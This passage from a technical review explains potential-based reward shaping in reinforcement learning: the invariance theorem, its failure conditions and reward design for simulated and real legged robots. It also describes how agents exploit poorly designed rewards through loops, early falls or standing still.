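In theory, the ideal potential is the *optimal value* V\*(s), the return from state s if the agent acts as well as possible. It equals the highest action value in that state. On the unshaped chain, without discounting, the four optimal values are 97, 98, 99 and 100. With these as the potentials, a move to the right gives a reward of −1 + 98 − 97 = 0, and a move to the left gives −1 + 97 − 98 = −2. The final move gives 100 + 0 − 100 = 0. The agent no longer has to work out which early moves led to the 100 at the end, because each mistake immediately brings a reward of −2.

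The same holds in general. With Φ = V\*, the average shaped reward for taking action a in state s is

Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The optimal value of every state in the shaped task is then zero, so there is nothing left to learn about the distant future. The catch is that anyone who knew V\* would have solved the task already. The practical advice that follows is to use a rough estimate of it.

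Ng and colleagues tried this on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each move cost 1 point. The agent could try to move north, south, east or west, and the attempt succeeded with probability 0.8. Otherwise it went in a random direction. In most places two of the four directions lead closer to the goal and two lead away, so the random moves roughly cancel and an attempt to approach the goal gains about 0.8 squares on average. An agent at Manhattan distance m (the number of rows plus the number of columns still to cross) therefore needs about m/0.8 moves and loses about that many points on the way. This gives the potential

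Φ₀(s) = −m/0.8

On a 10-by-10 grid, for instance, opposite corners are 18 moves apart and the potential at the start is −22.5. The experiments compared learning without shaping, with Φ₀, and with half of Φ₀, a deliberately poorer estimate.

Another experiment dealt with subgoals. The agent had to collect four flags in numerical order and then go to the goal. Its position alone doesn't show how far it has got, so the state also recorded which flags it had collected. With n subgoals done and t an estimate of the number of steps the task takes, the potential was

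Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

The formula treats the five stages as equally long and assumes that the agent is halfway through the current one. If t were 50, the potential would rise from −45 with no flags to −35 with one and −5 with all four. The agent would receive 10 points for each flag reached in the right order and nothing for moving between flags. This potential requires only a list of stages and a rough idea of the total length, whereas the distance potential requires a map. Ng and colleagues also tested a more finely tuned estimate.

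They reported that both kinds of potential can substantially reduce learning time. According to Khabibullaev and Dandekar, they also pointed out that a potential can be useful even when it is far from V\*. But these conditions were favorable. The first grid had no walls, so Manhattan distance equaled the length of the shortest route.

### Shaping as a first guess

Why a rough potential helps, and why it does no lasting harm, becomes clearer from a short proof by Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. It concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After every step it moves the entry for the action just taken by a fraction α of the error

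r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward received. The error is the gap between the old estimate and a new one based on what has just happened.

Wiewiora compares two learners. One receives potential-based shaping and starts with some table of values, such as all zeros. The other receives no shaping but starts with the same table with Φ(s) added to each value. If both learners get the same sequence of experiences, they change their tables by the same amounts at every step.

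The first move on the chain, from square 1 to square 2 without discounting, shows why. The shaped learner receives −1 + 3 = 2 and its table holds only zeros, so its error is 2. The unshaped learner receives −1, but its table already holds a value of 3 for the actions in square 2 and 0 for those in square 1, so its error is −1 + 3 − 0 = 2. The errors match because the potential adds the same 3 to both, through the shaped learner's reward and the unshaped learner's table. By induction, the tables always differ by exactly Φ(s).

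That difference is the same for every action in a state. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on how the actions compare, including the greedy rule (take the best) and its common variants that sometimes explore, so under these rules the two learners also behave alike. Wiewiora concludes that a designer using a table of values can skip the shaping rewards and include the potential in the starting values instead.

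Potential-based shaping therefore works like a first guess about which states are worth reaching. The guess influences what the learner explores early on, and experience gradually corrects it. The task's own reward still determines which behaviour is best. Experience does not correct a bonus that gives a net reward for loops, because the loop does increase the agent's total reward, and further learning makes the agent's estimate of that gain more accurate.

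A bad first guess can still slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks where the agent has to find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the time to first reach it grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the values are too high and the environment involves no chance, the time grows only polynomially, because each action the agent tries soon looks worse than the untried ones, so the agent moves on to those. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) also stresses that the theorem is about the policy learning should end up with, and that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily.

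Bahrpeyma points out that the equivalence is exact only for tables and similar simple cases. Modern agents use neural networks, where a designer can't simply set a starting value for each state. Wiewiora suggested that shaping might keep an advantage there, since the designer can compute Φ from information that the learner's representation lacks. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents, for example, saw only a small patch of the grid around them, while the designers computed the potential from the whole map.

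Their experiments compared two potentials, both in the exact form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). One used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other used the length of the shortest route around the obstacles. They measured learning speed by the success rate averaged over training, from 0 to 1, with ten runs in each condition. On the grid with a line of lava, agents with a 7-by-7-square view averaged 0.56 without shaping and 0.84 with the shortest-route potential. The straight-line potential gave 0.45, which is not reliably different from no shaping. This makes sense because most of the unshaped agents' failures came from never finding the gap, and the straight line to the goal usually doesn't lead through it. On the grid with a wall, the unshaped agents already averaged 0.89 and neither potential helped. With a 5-by-5 view on that grid, the straight-line potential lowered the average from 0.94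 to 0.82.

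## Where the guarantee stops, and other ways to remove loops

The invariance theorem covers the formula γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) only if γ matches the learner's discount factor and the potential Φ is zero wherever an episode ends. Many training set-ups break one of these conditions. Some violations do almost no harm, but others can make a crash near the goal more rewarding than a slow arrival.

### Leaving out the discount

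Many designers reward the plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), although the learner discounts later rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* acknowledges that its generated reward formulas don't enforce the discount correction and so carry no guarantee. To find out what this changes, add up the rewards of an endless episode:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after the first appears twice. Φ(s₁) has a weight of 1 in the first bracket and −γ in the second, which leaves 1 − γ. Φ(s₂) is left with γ(1 − γ), and so on. With a bounded potential, the total is

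−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

Compared with potential-based shaping, the agent receives a small extra reward on every step, equal to 1 − γ times the potential it has just reached. In the discounted total, the weights on these potentials add up to 1, so the extra rewards sum to an average that counts early potentials more and can't exceed the highest potential in the task. The total reward from a loop therefore can't keep growing with the horizon, whereas it could with the bicycle's reward.

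The wage can still change which route is best, because it favours early gains. Suppose the potential runs from 0 to 10 and finishing the task earns a reward of 1. A ten-step plan gains all 10 points of potential on its last step. At γ = 0.99 it is worth 0.99⁹ × 11, or about 10.05. A 38-step plan gains 8 points on its first step and 2 on its last. It is worth 8 + 0.99³⁷ × 3, or about 10.07, so the agent prefers it. With potential-based shaping and a final potential of zero, both plans would have a shaping total of zero, and the ten-step plan would be better because it finishes sooner.

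### Rewards for standing still

Including γ in the formula has a side effect of its own. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres. At γ = 0.99, a robot that stands still 100 metres away receives

0.99 × (−100) − (−100) = +1

on every step, and it would receive more if it stood further away.

In an endless episode this does no harm, because the discounted rewards add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the same total the robot would get by going to the goal.

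A time limit upsets this balance. If the limit is 100 steps and the designer computes the last potential as usual, the robot that stands still collects only 100 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 63. If a fall also ends the episode, with a potential of zero, a robot that falls on its first step receives the whole 100. Falling is then the best policy for a robot that is too slow to get near the goal in time, unless the task's own penalty for a fall outweighs the difference.

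Without discounting, however, the robot earns 324 by standing still for 324 steps and only about 150 by walking to the goal at a metre per step. This matters because learning algorithms don't always respond to the exact discounted return. PPO works largely with sums over short stretches, and many set-ups also rescale the rewards.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar looked for this effect on their grid with a wall. They gave agents a 5-by-5 view and the shortest-route potential, scaled to −1 at the start. Three of the ten runs never learned and got stuck in loops. In those runs, an episode that timed out collected more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than one that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14), which suggested that the reward for standing still was causing the loops. They then added 1 to the potential of every non-final state, which turned this reward into a small penalty. Two of ten runs still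 never learned, while all ten runs without shaping learned. The reward for standing still therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the cause of the loops remains unknown.

In theory, adding a constant to every non-final potential does not change which policies are best, because it shifts every policy's return equally. In practice, Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the constant can determine whether an agent learns in a reasonable time. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential raises the reward for every step between non-final states by b. If a task gives a reward of −1 per step and the agent's value estimates start at zero, every action it tries looks worse than the untried ones, even moves towards the goal. Setting b = 1 cancels this penalty, so moves that raise the potential enough stand out from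 the rest.

They tested this on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. The agent loses 1 point per step, and they used the car's speed as the potential. Only offsets of b = 0 and b = 1 produced agents that solved the task reliably, and b = 1 produced the best ones. Speed is a measure of activity, but it is safe as a potential because slowing down takes away the reward the car gained by speeding up.

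The offset has a drawback at the end of an episode. On a grid with a penalty of 1 per step and γ = 0.95, b = 1 lowers every non-final potential by 20. The agent then receives a reward of about 20 however the episode ends, even if it reaches the 250-step time limit, because Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero there. In some of their five runs the agent learned very quickly, but in others it kept returning to a square where time had once run out.

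Positive potentials have the opposite problem: small steps forward can bring a penalty. If the potential is the distance from the start, a robot that moves from metre 100 to metre 101 at γ = 0.99 receives 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01. Smaller steps fare worse. Müller and Kudenko therefore use an exponential potential, such as 32 raised to the power Φ, with Φ scaled to run from 0 to 1. A gain of δ then gives a shaping reward of

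32^Φ × (γ × 32^δ − 1)

The sign of the reward depends only on δ, so the step size needed to count as progress is the same everywhere. At γ = 0.99, any gain above about 0.3% of the full range gives a positive reward.

### The potential at the end of an episode

The shaping rewards of an N-step episode add up to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), and the agent's actions determine the final state, s_N. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states, each one step away. The first earns a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second earns no task reward but has a potential of 1,000. From a state with zero potential, the agent receives 100 + 10γ for reaching the first and 1,000γ for reaching the second, so it prefers the one with no task reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

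The mistake can also reward an agent for failing near its goal. Suppose the corridor robot's potential is its distance from the start, a fall ends the episode, and reaching the door earns 1. The table gives the discounted totals at γ = 0.99.

| How the episode ends | Final potential set to zero | Final potential kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the door after 20 steps | 0.83 | 17.2 |
| At the door after 40 steps | 0.68 | 14.1 |
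| Fall at metre 19 after 19 steps | 0 | 15.7 |

If the final potential stays in the sum, falling one metre short of the door gives the robot more reward than reaching the door by a cautious 40-step route. Setting the final potential to zero makes reaching the door worth more than falling, because the last step then subtracts all the reward the robot received for getting close.

Grześ had earlier proposed paying no shaping reward on the last step, but he explains that this doesn't work because the sum then keeps the potential of the second-to-last state instead of the last. His rule is to set the potential to zero wherever a training run stops, including at a time limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in runs that continue past it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead compute the potential as usual at the time limit, because running out of time doesn't finish the task. With γ = 0.99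 and 324 steps, the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential. With a short limit, such as the 100 steps above, it can be large.

Setting the final potential to zero is correct in theory but can make learning harder. A robot that steps from metre 19 through the door receives 1 − 19 = −18, a large penalty at the moment it succeeds. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) avoid this by keeping the potential below 0.9 when the goal is worth 1, so that arriving always earns a positive reward.

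With negative potentials, the last step brings a bonus even if the agent has failed. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid with lava, when the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, an agent halfway there receives about +0.5 for stepping into the lava and at most about +0.12 for a step towards the goal. The discounted shaping total is the same for both endings, so dying is never the best policy. But an untrained agent responds to the immediate bonus first. With a 7-by-7 view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 training steps ended in lava with this potential, compared with 23% without shaping. With a 5-by-5 view, the figures were 58% and 19%. The theorem is therefore little help to someone training a real robot, which can break while it learns.

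### Progress as shaping and progress as the objective

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies under the task's own reward, including any that exploit mistakes in that reward. If a robot arm's task reward counts a flipped Lego block as stacked, shaping leaves flipping as good a policy as before and may help the robot discover it sooner.

*medR* (2026), a paper on learning treatment decisions from clinical data, starts from this limitation. The obvious task reward is whether the patient survives, but invariance would be useful only if that reward already defined ideal care. The paper therefore builds the reward itself from potentials that measure the patient's condition, which makes progress the objective.

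If a potential-based reward is the only reward and the final potential is set to zero, every policy has the same return, −Φ(first state), and the agent has no reason to prefer one policy over another. To make progress the objective, the designer has to keep the final potential in the sum. Without discounting, the return is then Φ(final state) − Φ(first state), so the agent tries to finish with as high a potential as it can. Some language-agent systems keep the final potential for this reason. However, doing so removes the protection against a badly chosen potential, so any error in Φ becomes an error in the goal.

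An experiment by Müller and Kudenko shows how much that protection can matter. They had a small vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, compare pairs of pictures of a simulated robot arm and choose the one where the arm was closer to completing a task. They then used these choices to train a model that scores any picture. One group of agents received the task's sparse reward plus potential-based shaping derived from the score. Another group received the score itself as an added reward on every step. Each condition had five runs.

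Adding the score directly helped about as much as shaping on two tasks, opening a window and opening a microwave. On three others (pressing a button, turning on a stove burner and switching on a light), adding the score interfered with learning the task, while shaping did better than the sparse reward. The model's choices were right only 59% to 70% of the time on these three tasks, where chance was 49.5%. On two more tasks, the model's choices were no better than chance, but shaping still did slightly better than the sparse reward alone. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the choice of objective, because a score added on every step also builds up while the agent waits.

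They also replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate, and trained 20 agents at each rate to open a door. When most answers were wrong, the agents tended to start more slowly than agents without shaping, but they still learned the task even when every answer was wrong.

### Potentials that change during training

In that experiment the potential changed as the model saw more pictures, which the 1999 theorem doesn't cover. An extension by Devlin and Kudenko from 2012 does. As Bahrpeyma sets it out, the shaping reward becomes

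γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

where Φₖ is the potential in force when the agent leaves s and Φₖ₊₁ the one in force when it arrives in s′. The terms still cancel in pairs, because the potential added on arrival is the one subtracted at the next departure.

Algorithms that store old experience and learn from it repeatedly can break this pairing. Suppose an update raises every potential by 3. If the software keeps the old departure value of each stored step but recomputes the arrival value, every replayed step is credited with about 3 points of progress that never happened. Bahrpeyma avoids this by recomputing both values with the current potential, as Müller and Kudenko do. Each version of the reward then has the ordinary potential-based form, but the reward still changes slightly between versions, and the theorem doesn't establish how well the learner will cope with those changes.

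Potentials can also depend on the action, so that a designer can recommend a specific move, such as turning left at a certain point. Each action's learned value is then lowered by that action's potential, which can change which action looks best. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 9, and the designer gives the first a potential of 5 and the second a potential of 0. The learned values are 5 and 9, so the agent wrongly picks the second action. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) corrects this by adding each action's potential back to its learned value before the agent chooses.

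*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, by Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, proposed letting designers write any bonus and converting it into a potential learned alongside the task. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and a bonus for every move right or down. Agents given the bonus directly got worse over 100 episodes as they discovered a loop, while agents given the converted version learned faster than agents with no bonus. However, *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) reports a later proof that the conversion doesn't preserve the best policy in general. The agent was supposed to add back the potential's starting value, which was zero, but the learned potential soon differed from action to action.

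Other extensions let the potential depend on the whole history of an episode. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) allows it to depend on any variable, as long as the agent's current action can't change the potential that the formula subtracts for that step. Bahrpeyma describes a related method that gives curiosity bonuses (rewards for seeing something new) and subtracts them before the episode ends. The amount subtracted has to grow with the delay to make up for discounting. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 2 requires subtracting about 2.21 ten steps later.

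Histories matter for language-model agents because their record of messages and tool results never repeats. *HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) proves that shaping is safe for tasks with a fixed number of steps if the potential is zero after the last one. It also proves that a bonus for a particular action, such as checking one's work, can change which policy is best. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) gives a more general condition. Step rewards are safe exactly when, after every possible history, any action that maximises the total step reward also maximises the final outcome. Potential-based shaping meets this condition by construction. To check any other step reward, the designer has to compare the actions' long-run values, which usually means solving the task first.

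### Rewarding only new ground

Designers who don't want a potential have simpler ways to stop loops. One is to reward the agent only for progress beyond its previous best in the episode. If M is that best, the reward is the amount by which the new state exceeds M, or zero if it doesn't. The corridor robot earns 10 for its first trip to metre 10 and nothing for repeating it. The one-sided bonus that ruined Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents also didn't penalize retreat, but it rewarded them again for regaining lost ground.

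This reward depends on the robot's record, the furthest point it has reached, as well as its current position. A move from metre 5 to metre 6 earns 1 if the robot has never been beyond metre 5, and 0 if it has already reached metre 10. A learner given only the position averages the two cases, so it overestimates the value of covering old ground. It also can't learn a policy such as "explore until the record stops rising, then go to the charger", because the record isn't among its inputs.

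The solution is to make M part of the state. The reward is then M′ − M, the change in a potential that can never fall. If the agent returns to the same position with the same M, it has earned nothing, so no cycle has a positive total reward.

Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, generalise this idea with a monitor, a small program that runs alongside the task. It stores quantities such as the highest value so far, and it can track whether one event has happened before another. They prove that once the monitor's memory is part of the state, a policy that depends only on the current state can be optimal. Their monitors give the stored score as reward on every step, so a designer who wanted to reward new records would reward increases in that score instead.

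A designer who uses a best-so-far reward gives up control over what happens after the peak. A robot that reaches metre 19 and then rolls back to the start keeps its 19 points. This works well enough when one visit is enough, but poorly when the gain has to last.

Rewarding each checkpoint only once has much the same effect with coarser steps. It also needs memory, because the reward for crossing the line at metre 5 depends on whether the robot has crossed it before. If the robot can reach ten checkpoints in any order, the state needs ten yes-or-no entries, which can form 1,024 combinations. The rewards can also draw the agent off its route. If the goal is close and worth 1, a checkpoint worth 0.2 justifies a detour of roughly 20 steps at γ = 0.99.

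Requiring the checkpoints in a fixed order reduces the memory to a single counter, with 11 possible values for ten checkpoints. It also prevents the agent from picking out the easy ones. But the designer has to know a good order in advance. An agent that finds a shortcut past checkpoint 4 earns nothing for checkpoints 5 to 10, even if the shortcut is sensible.

If the state includes the counter, a designer can also use the counter as a potential, as Ng and colleagues did with their flags. Bahrpeyma points out that potentials based on the current step of a plan are ordinary fixed potentials on a larger state, so the original theorem applies. The designer needs to use the discounted formula and set the final potential to zero, which means taking back the checkpoint rewards at the end. The agent then loses no total reward by taking a shortcut.

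### Charging for time and stopping stalled runs

A charge for every step removes a loop if it exceeds what the loop earns per step. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle, rewarded at 1 point per metre of approach, would earn about a third of a point per metre while circling. Suppose it rides at a steady speed and the designer charges the equivalent of 0.4 points per metre. A lap of 126 metres then loses about 10 points, while riding a kilometre straight to the goal still earns 600. Any charge between about a third of a point and 1 point per metre would make circling lose points while riding straight to the goal still earned them. No such charge exists for a robot rewarded for speed, because a metre of circling earns the same as a metre towards the door, so a charge large enough to stop the circling also cancels the reward for going the right way.

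A penalty on every step also gives the agent a reason to end the episode any way it can. Suppose the penalty is 1 per step, the goal is worth 100 and the agent is 200 steps away. Without discounting, reaching the goal gives a total of −100 and falling over immediately gives about −1, so the agent does better to fall unless falling has its own penalty. Müller and Kudenko note that if every step has the same penalty and reaching the goal earns nothing extra, potential-based shaping can't give the agent a reason to prefer the goal to other endings.

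The designer can instead end an episode when the agent has made no new progress for some time. This limits how much reward a loop can earn, but looping still adds to the agent's total. In the chain of four squares with the flat bonus, if the episode ends after 20 moves without a new best position, an agent on the second square can move back and forth for 18 moves, earn about 9 points and then advance before the episode ends. It can do the same on each of the next two squares.

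A short limit prevents more of this, but it also stops agents that have to retreat before they can advance, such as a robot backing out of a dead end. Like a best-so-far reward, the rule needs memory, because an agent that can't tell how long it has been stalled can't predict when the episode will end. And if the rewards are mostly negative, the agent may learn to stall on purpose, because ending the episode early avoids further penalties.

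## Walking and running: velocity, displacement, effort and staying upright

The standard rewards for simulated walkers combine a velocity term, a charge for effort and sometimes a bonus for not falling. HalfCheetah and Ant are two common test bodies. HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner that can't turn left or right. On each step of 0.05 seconds, according to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* (the foundation maintains the Gymnasium library), it receives

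r = Δx / 0.05 − 0.1 × (sum of the squared torques)

Here Δx is the change in the x-coordinate of its front tip. Each of its six motors applies a torque between −1 and 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds, and a fall doesn't end it.

Ant has four legs and eight motors. Gymnasium gives its reward as

r = 1 + Δx / 0.05 − 0.5 × (sum of the squared torques) − contact cost

The 1 is a bonus for each step on which Ant is "healthy", which mainly means that its torso is between 0.2 and 1 metre above the ground. The episode ends if the torso leaves that range. The contact cost penalises hard impacts, but it can't exceed about 0.04 per step, so the examples below ignore it.

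Summed over an episode, HalfCheetah's velocity term, like Ant's, equals 20 times the net displacement along x. Both terms are therefore progress rewards with the x-coordinate as the potential. Because there is no other task and the final potential stays in the sum, progress along x is the objective itself.

The forward reward counts only distance in one direction, however the body covers it. An Ant that runs 30 metres sideways gets no reward for that distance, and a HalfCheetah that slides forward on its back gets as much per metre as one that runs on its feet.

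### Which way is forward

Many robots measure velocity in the *body frame*, a set of axes that turns with the robot. In this frame, the rewards for going out and coming back no longer cancel. Suppose Ant runs at 1 metre per second for a full episode, always facing the way it is going. The table gives the total velocity reward under each measure.

| Route | World frame | Body frame |
| --- | --- | --- |
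| 50 m along the x-axis | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Five laps of a circle 10 m round | 0 | 1,000 |
| 50 m at right angles to the x-axis | 0 | 1,000 |
| 50 m the wrong way along the x-axis | −1,000 | 1,000 |

When the reward is computed in the body frame, the agent receives the same reward on all four routes. It has no reason to prefer the circle on open ground, but it does once the straight route leads to something difficult.

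*Extreme Parkour with Legged Robots* (2023) deals with this case. Its designers wanted a robot to cross obstacles, and they measured velocity in the world frame to prevent it from turning around the obstacle instead. They placed waypoints on the terrain and used the reward

r = min(velocity towards the next waypoint, commanded speed)

Rewarding velocity towards a waypoint, up to a maximum speed, is a progress reward with a cap, because that velocity is the rate at which the distance to the waypoint shrinks. The cap can't create a cycle with positive total reward, because it only lowers the reward for approaching and leaves the penalty for retreating unchanged.

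A robot rewarded for forward velocity in its own frame can also earn reward by tipping over, because its forward axis tips down with it and part of the fall counts as forward motion. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, trained a real four-legged robot to walk in about 20 minutes, without training in simulation first. When they used this reward in early experiments, the robot dived forward. In the extreme case, a robot pointing straight down and falling at 1 metre per second has a forward velocity of 1 metre per second. Smith and colleagues fixed this by projecting the forward velocity onto the ground plane, which makes it zero in that case.

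The projection corrects for tilt, but "forward" still turns with the robot. Their reward subtracts 0.1 times the squared turning rate, which discourages spinning but hardly affects wide circles. A robot that runs at 1 metre per second around a circle 10 metres in circumference turns at 0.63 radians per second and loses about 0.04 per step, out of a maximum of 1. The weak penalty on circling did little harm because they wanted a robot that could walk, with no particular destination. When the robot was about to leave the training area, someone picked it up and moved it, and it received a reward of 0 while off the ground.

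### Effort and staying upright

At full torque on all six motors, HalfCheetah loses 0.6 reward per step, so its net reward is positive at any speed above 0.6 metres per second. Ant loses 4 per step at full torque. An untrained Ant that picks torques at random between −1 and 1 loses about 1.33 per step (the average squared torque is a third, and 0.5 × 8 × ⅓ ≈ 1.33) and on average doesn't move forward. The easiest way for it to improve is to use less torque. This may be why the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, a guide for people who bring in their own robots, recommends setting the control cost weight to 0 at first and increasing it as needed.

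On difficult obstacles, the parkour robot tended to step close to the edge because this used less energy.

HalfCheetah receives no reward for standing still, so running is better whenever the reward for moving forward exceeds the penalty for effort. Ant receives a bonus of 1,000 for standing still through a whole episode. It receives the same bonus if it walks without falling, so the bonus affects the choice between walking and standing only when walking risks a fall.

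If each step of walking has a 0.2% risk of a fall that ends the episode, the robot lasts about 430 steps on average instead of 1,000. Without discounting, walking must yield an extra 1.3 reward per step, after subtracting the penalty for effort, to make up for the lost bonuses. Humanoid, a two-legged body with a bonus of 5 per step, would need an extra 6.6. With a discount factor of 0.99, most of the lost bonuses are too far in the future to have much effect, so the two figures fall to about 0.2 and 1.0.

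Some algorithms do learn policies that stand still. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) points out that Humanoid can earn a reward of nearly 5,000 by standing for 1,000 steps. The paper's algorithm makes random changes to a policy and moves towards those that score higher. With a bonus for staying upright, it found policies that stood still for the whole episode, so the researchers subtracted the bonus during training. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) reports the same behaviour and remedy on Humanoid.

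Removing the bonus can also be a mistake. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, then tested every policy without the bonus. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. With no bonus, the agent had too much trouble finding a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5, it exploited the bonus and neglected the rest of the reward. These results may differ from the Humanoid results partly because of the algorithms. TD3, which trained the walker, learns from individual steps with discounted future rewards, while random search compares the totals of whole episodes, where a fall lowers the total by thousands of points.

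If the bonus is too small, falling early can look better than staying upright. The untrained Ant receives 1 per step for being healthy and loses 1.33 for effort, a net loss of 0.33 per step. It loses about 330 if it thrashes about until the end of the episode, but only about 7 if it leaves the healthy range after 20 steps. Keeping still would be better than falling, because it earns the bonus and incurs no effort penalty, but an agent that has only ever thrashed about has no evidence of that.

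The incentive to end an episode early is stronger when the robot can't avoid the penalty by keeping still. In *APEX*, Wang, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to climb onto and off platforms up to 0.8 metres high, which is more than its leg length. The task reward is 0 on a step that beats the robot's best progress so far in the episode, and −1 on every other step. A robot that hasn't learned to climb loses 1 on almost every step, so on this reward alone it would do best to end the episode quickly. Wang and colleagues therefore add a constant survival bonus. A bonus of more than 1 per step makes continuing worthwhile even without progress, while a smaller one only weakens the incentive to quit.

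The penalty compares each step with the best so far because a comparison with the previous step is easy to exploit. A robot that rocked back and forth would then avoid the penalty on half its steps, and one that crept forward nine times and then slipped all the way back would avoid it on nine steps out of ten. Under an ordinary progress reward, by contrast, the slip would subtract as much as the nine small gains had added.

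The size of an improvement doesn't affect Wang and colleagues' reward either. They see this as an advantage, because the robot has no incentive to rush and can keep one leg on the ground until the other is secure on the platform. But it still loses 1 for each step it waits, so a slow, steady climb earns more than one with bursts and rests.

### Following a commanded velocity

Designers of legged robots now usually reward them for matching a *velocity command*. The command typically consists of a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate, all in the robot's own frame. The closer the robot's motion is to the command, the more reward it receives. In *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (2024), one part of the reward is

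exp(−2 × e²)

where e is the difference between the actual and the commanded velocity in metres per second. A perfect match earns 1, an error of 0.5 earns 0.61, and an error of 1 earns 0.14.

This is an activity reward by design. A robot commanded to move forward at 1 metre per second while turning at 0.5 radians per second walks in a circle with a radius of 2 metres, and it earns the full reward on every lap if it follows the command. The designer wants this positive reward cycle, because a person with a joystick or a separate planning program decides where the robot should go, and the walking policy only has to carry out the instruction. The reward also stops rising once the robot reaches the commanded speed, so the robot gains nothing by going faster.

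In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 90-centimetre humanoid to follow velocity commands over rough ground. It senses the terrain with a depth camera, and its policy chooses whether to walk, climb or vault, with no instruction beyond the velocity command. They contrast it with an earlier humanoid that seemed to move towards any obstacle ahead and couldn't follow a velocity command accurately. *ViSiR-Parkour* (2026) also defines its task as training a single policy that lets a legged robot follow a velocity command.

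Commands also let one policy learn several speeds. Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, trained a simulated rat at six target speeds from 0 to 1 metre per second, with an extra reward for its pose when standing. The same model learned to stand, walk, trot and bound. A reward for displacement alone would have favoured the fastest gait and would not have rewarded standing still.

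There are practical reasons as well. The robot gets feedback on every step, and a designer who trains it outdoors doesn't need to know its position. Smith and colleagues used an external tracking system for their first indoor experiments. Outdoors they relied on a velocity estimate from the robot's own sensors, which systematically underestimated its speed but was good enough for the robot to learn to walk.

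A reward for matching a commanded velocity may also encourage a robot to exceed it, however. The reward for the wheeled-legged robots has a second part, which multiplies the commanded velocity by the actual velocity in that direction. With a command of 1 metre per second, a robot that obeys exactly earns 1 from each part, for a total of 2. At 3 metres per second, the matching part is almost zero but the second part is 3, so the robot would earn more by going at three times the commanded speed. Something else, such as the limits of its motors, has to hold its speed down.

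*Hiking in the Wild* (2026) warns that if designers draw velocity commands at random during training, a humanoid may spin in place instead of crossing obstacles. Its method picks a reachable flat patch of ground as a goal and calculates the command from the direction of that patch. The robot is still rewarded for matching a velocity, but doing so now brings it closer to the goal. Because the goal is usually far away, the robot would get little practice at turning on the spot, so a small share of the simulated robots receive only turning commands.

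Velocity tracking works best for steady, repetitive gaits. Wang and colleagues used it for walking and crawling, but not for climbing, where the right speed and contact points change from one phase to the next.

### Potential-based shaping on a humanoid

Designers usually reward good posture, such as an upright torso, at every time step, in addition to rewarding the policy for following commands. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tested whether potential-based shaping would work better. They trained a policy to run by controlling the ten leg joints of a simulated MIT Humanoid with its arms fixed.

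The baseline reward gave up to 10 per step for matching the commanded linear velocity and up to 5 for matching the turning rate. It penalised effort and jerky movement, and subtracted 100 when an episode ended in failure, for example because the robot tipped too far. Jeon and colleagues then added three posture scores, which measured how upright the torso was, how close the body's height was to 0.6 metres, and how straight and symmetrical the legs were. One group of policies received the scores themselves on every step, another received the change in each score from one step to the next, and a third received only the baseline reward. Each group had ten runs of about half an hour, with 4,096 simulated robots per run. The comparison counted only the baseline reward, so the posture terms couldn't inflate the results.

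All three groups ended up with similar baseline rewards, though the potential-based group learned slightly faster and finished slightly higher. In studies on grids and other simple systems, shaping often speeds up learning considerably. One likely reason it helped less here is that the reward for following a velocity command already gives feedback on every step.

The potential-based group's results were more consistent, though. The variance between its ten runs was 0.946, compared with 1.905 for the direct posture rewards and 2.025 for the baseline alone. The baseline policies also often failed during fast turns. They tended to run with their legs turned inward, which both kinds of posture reward corrected.

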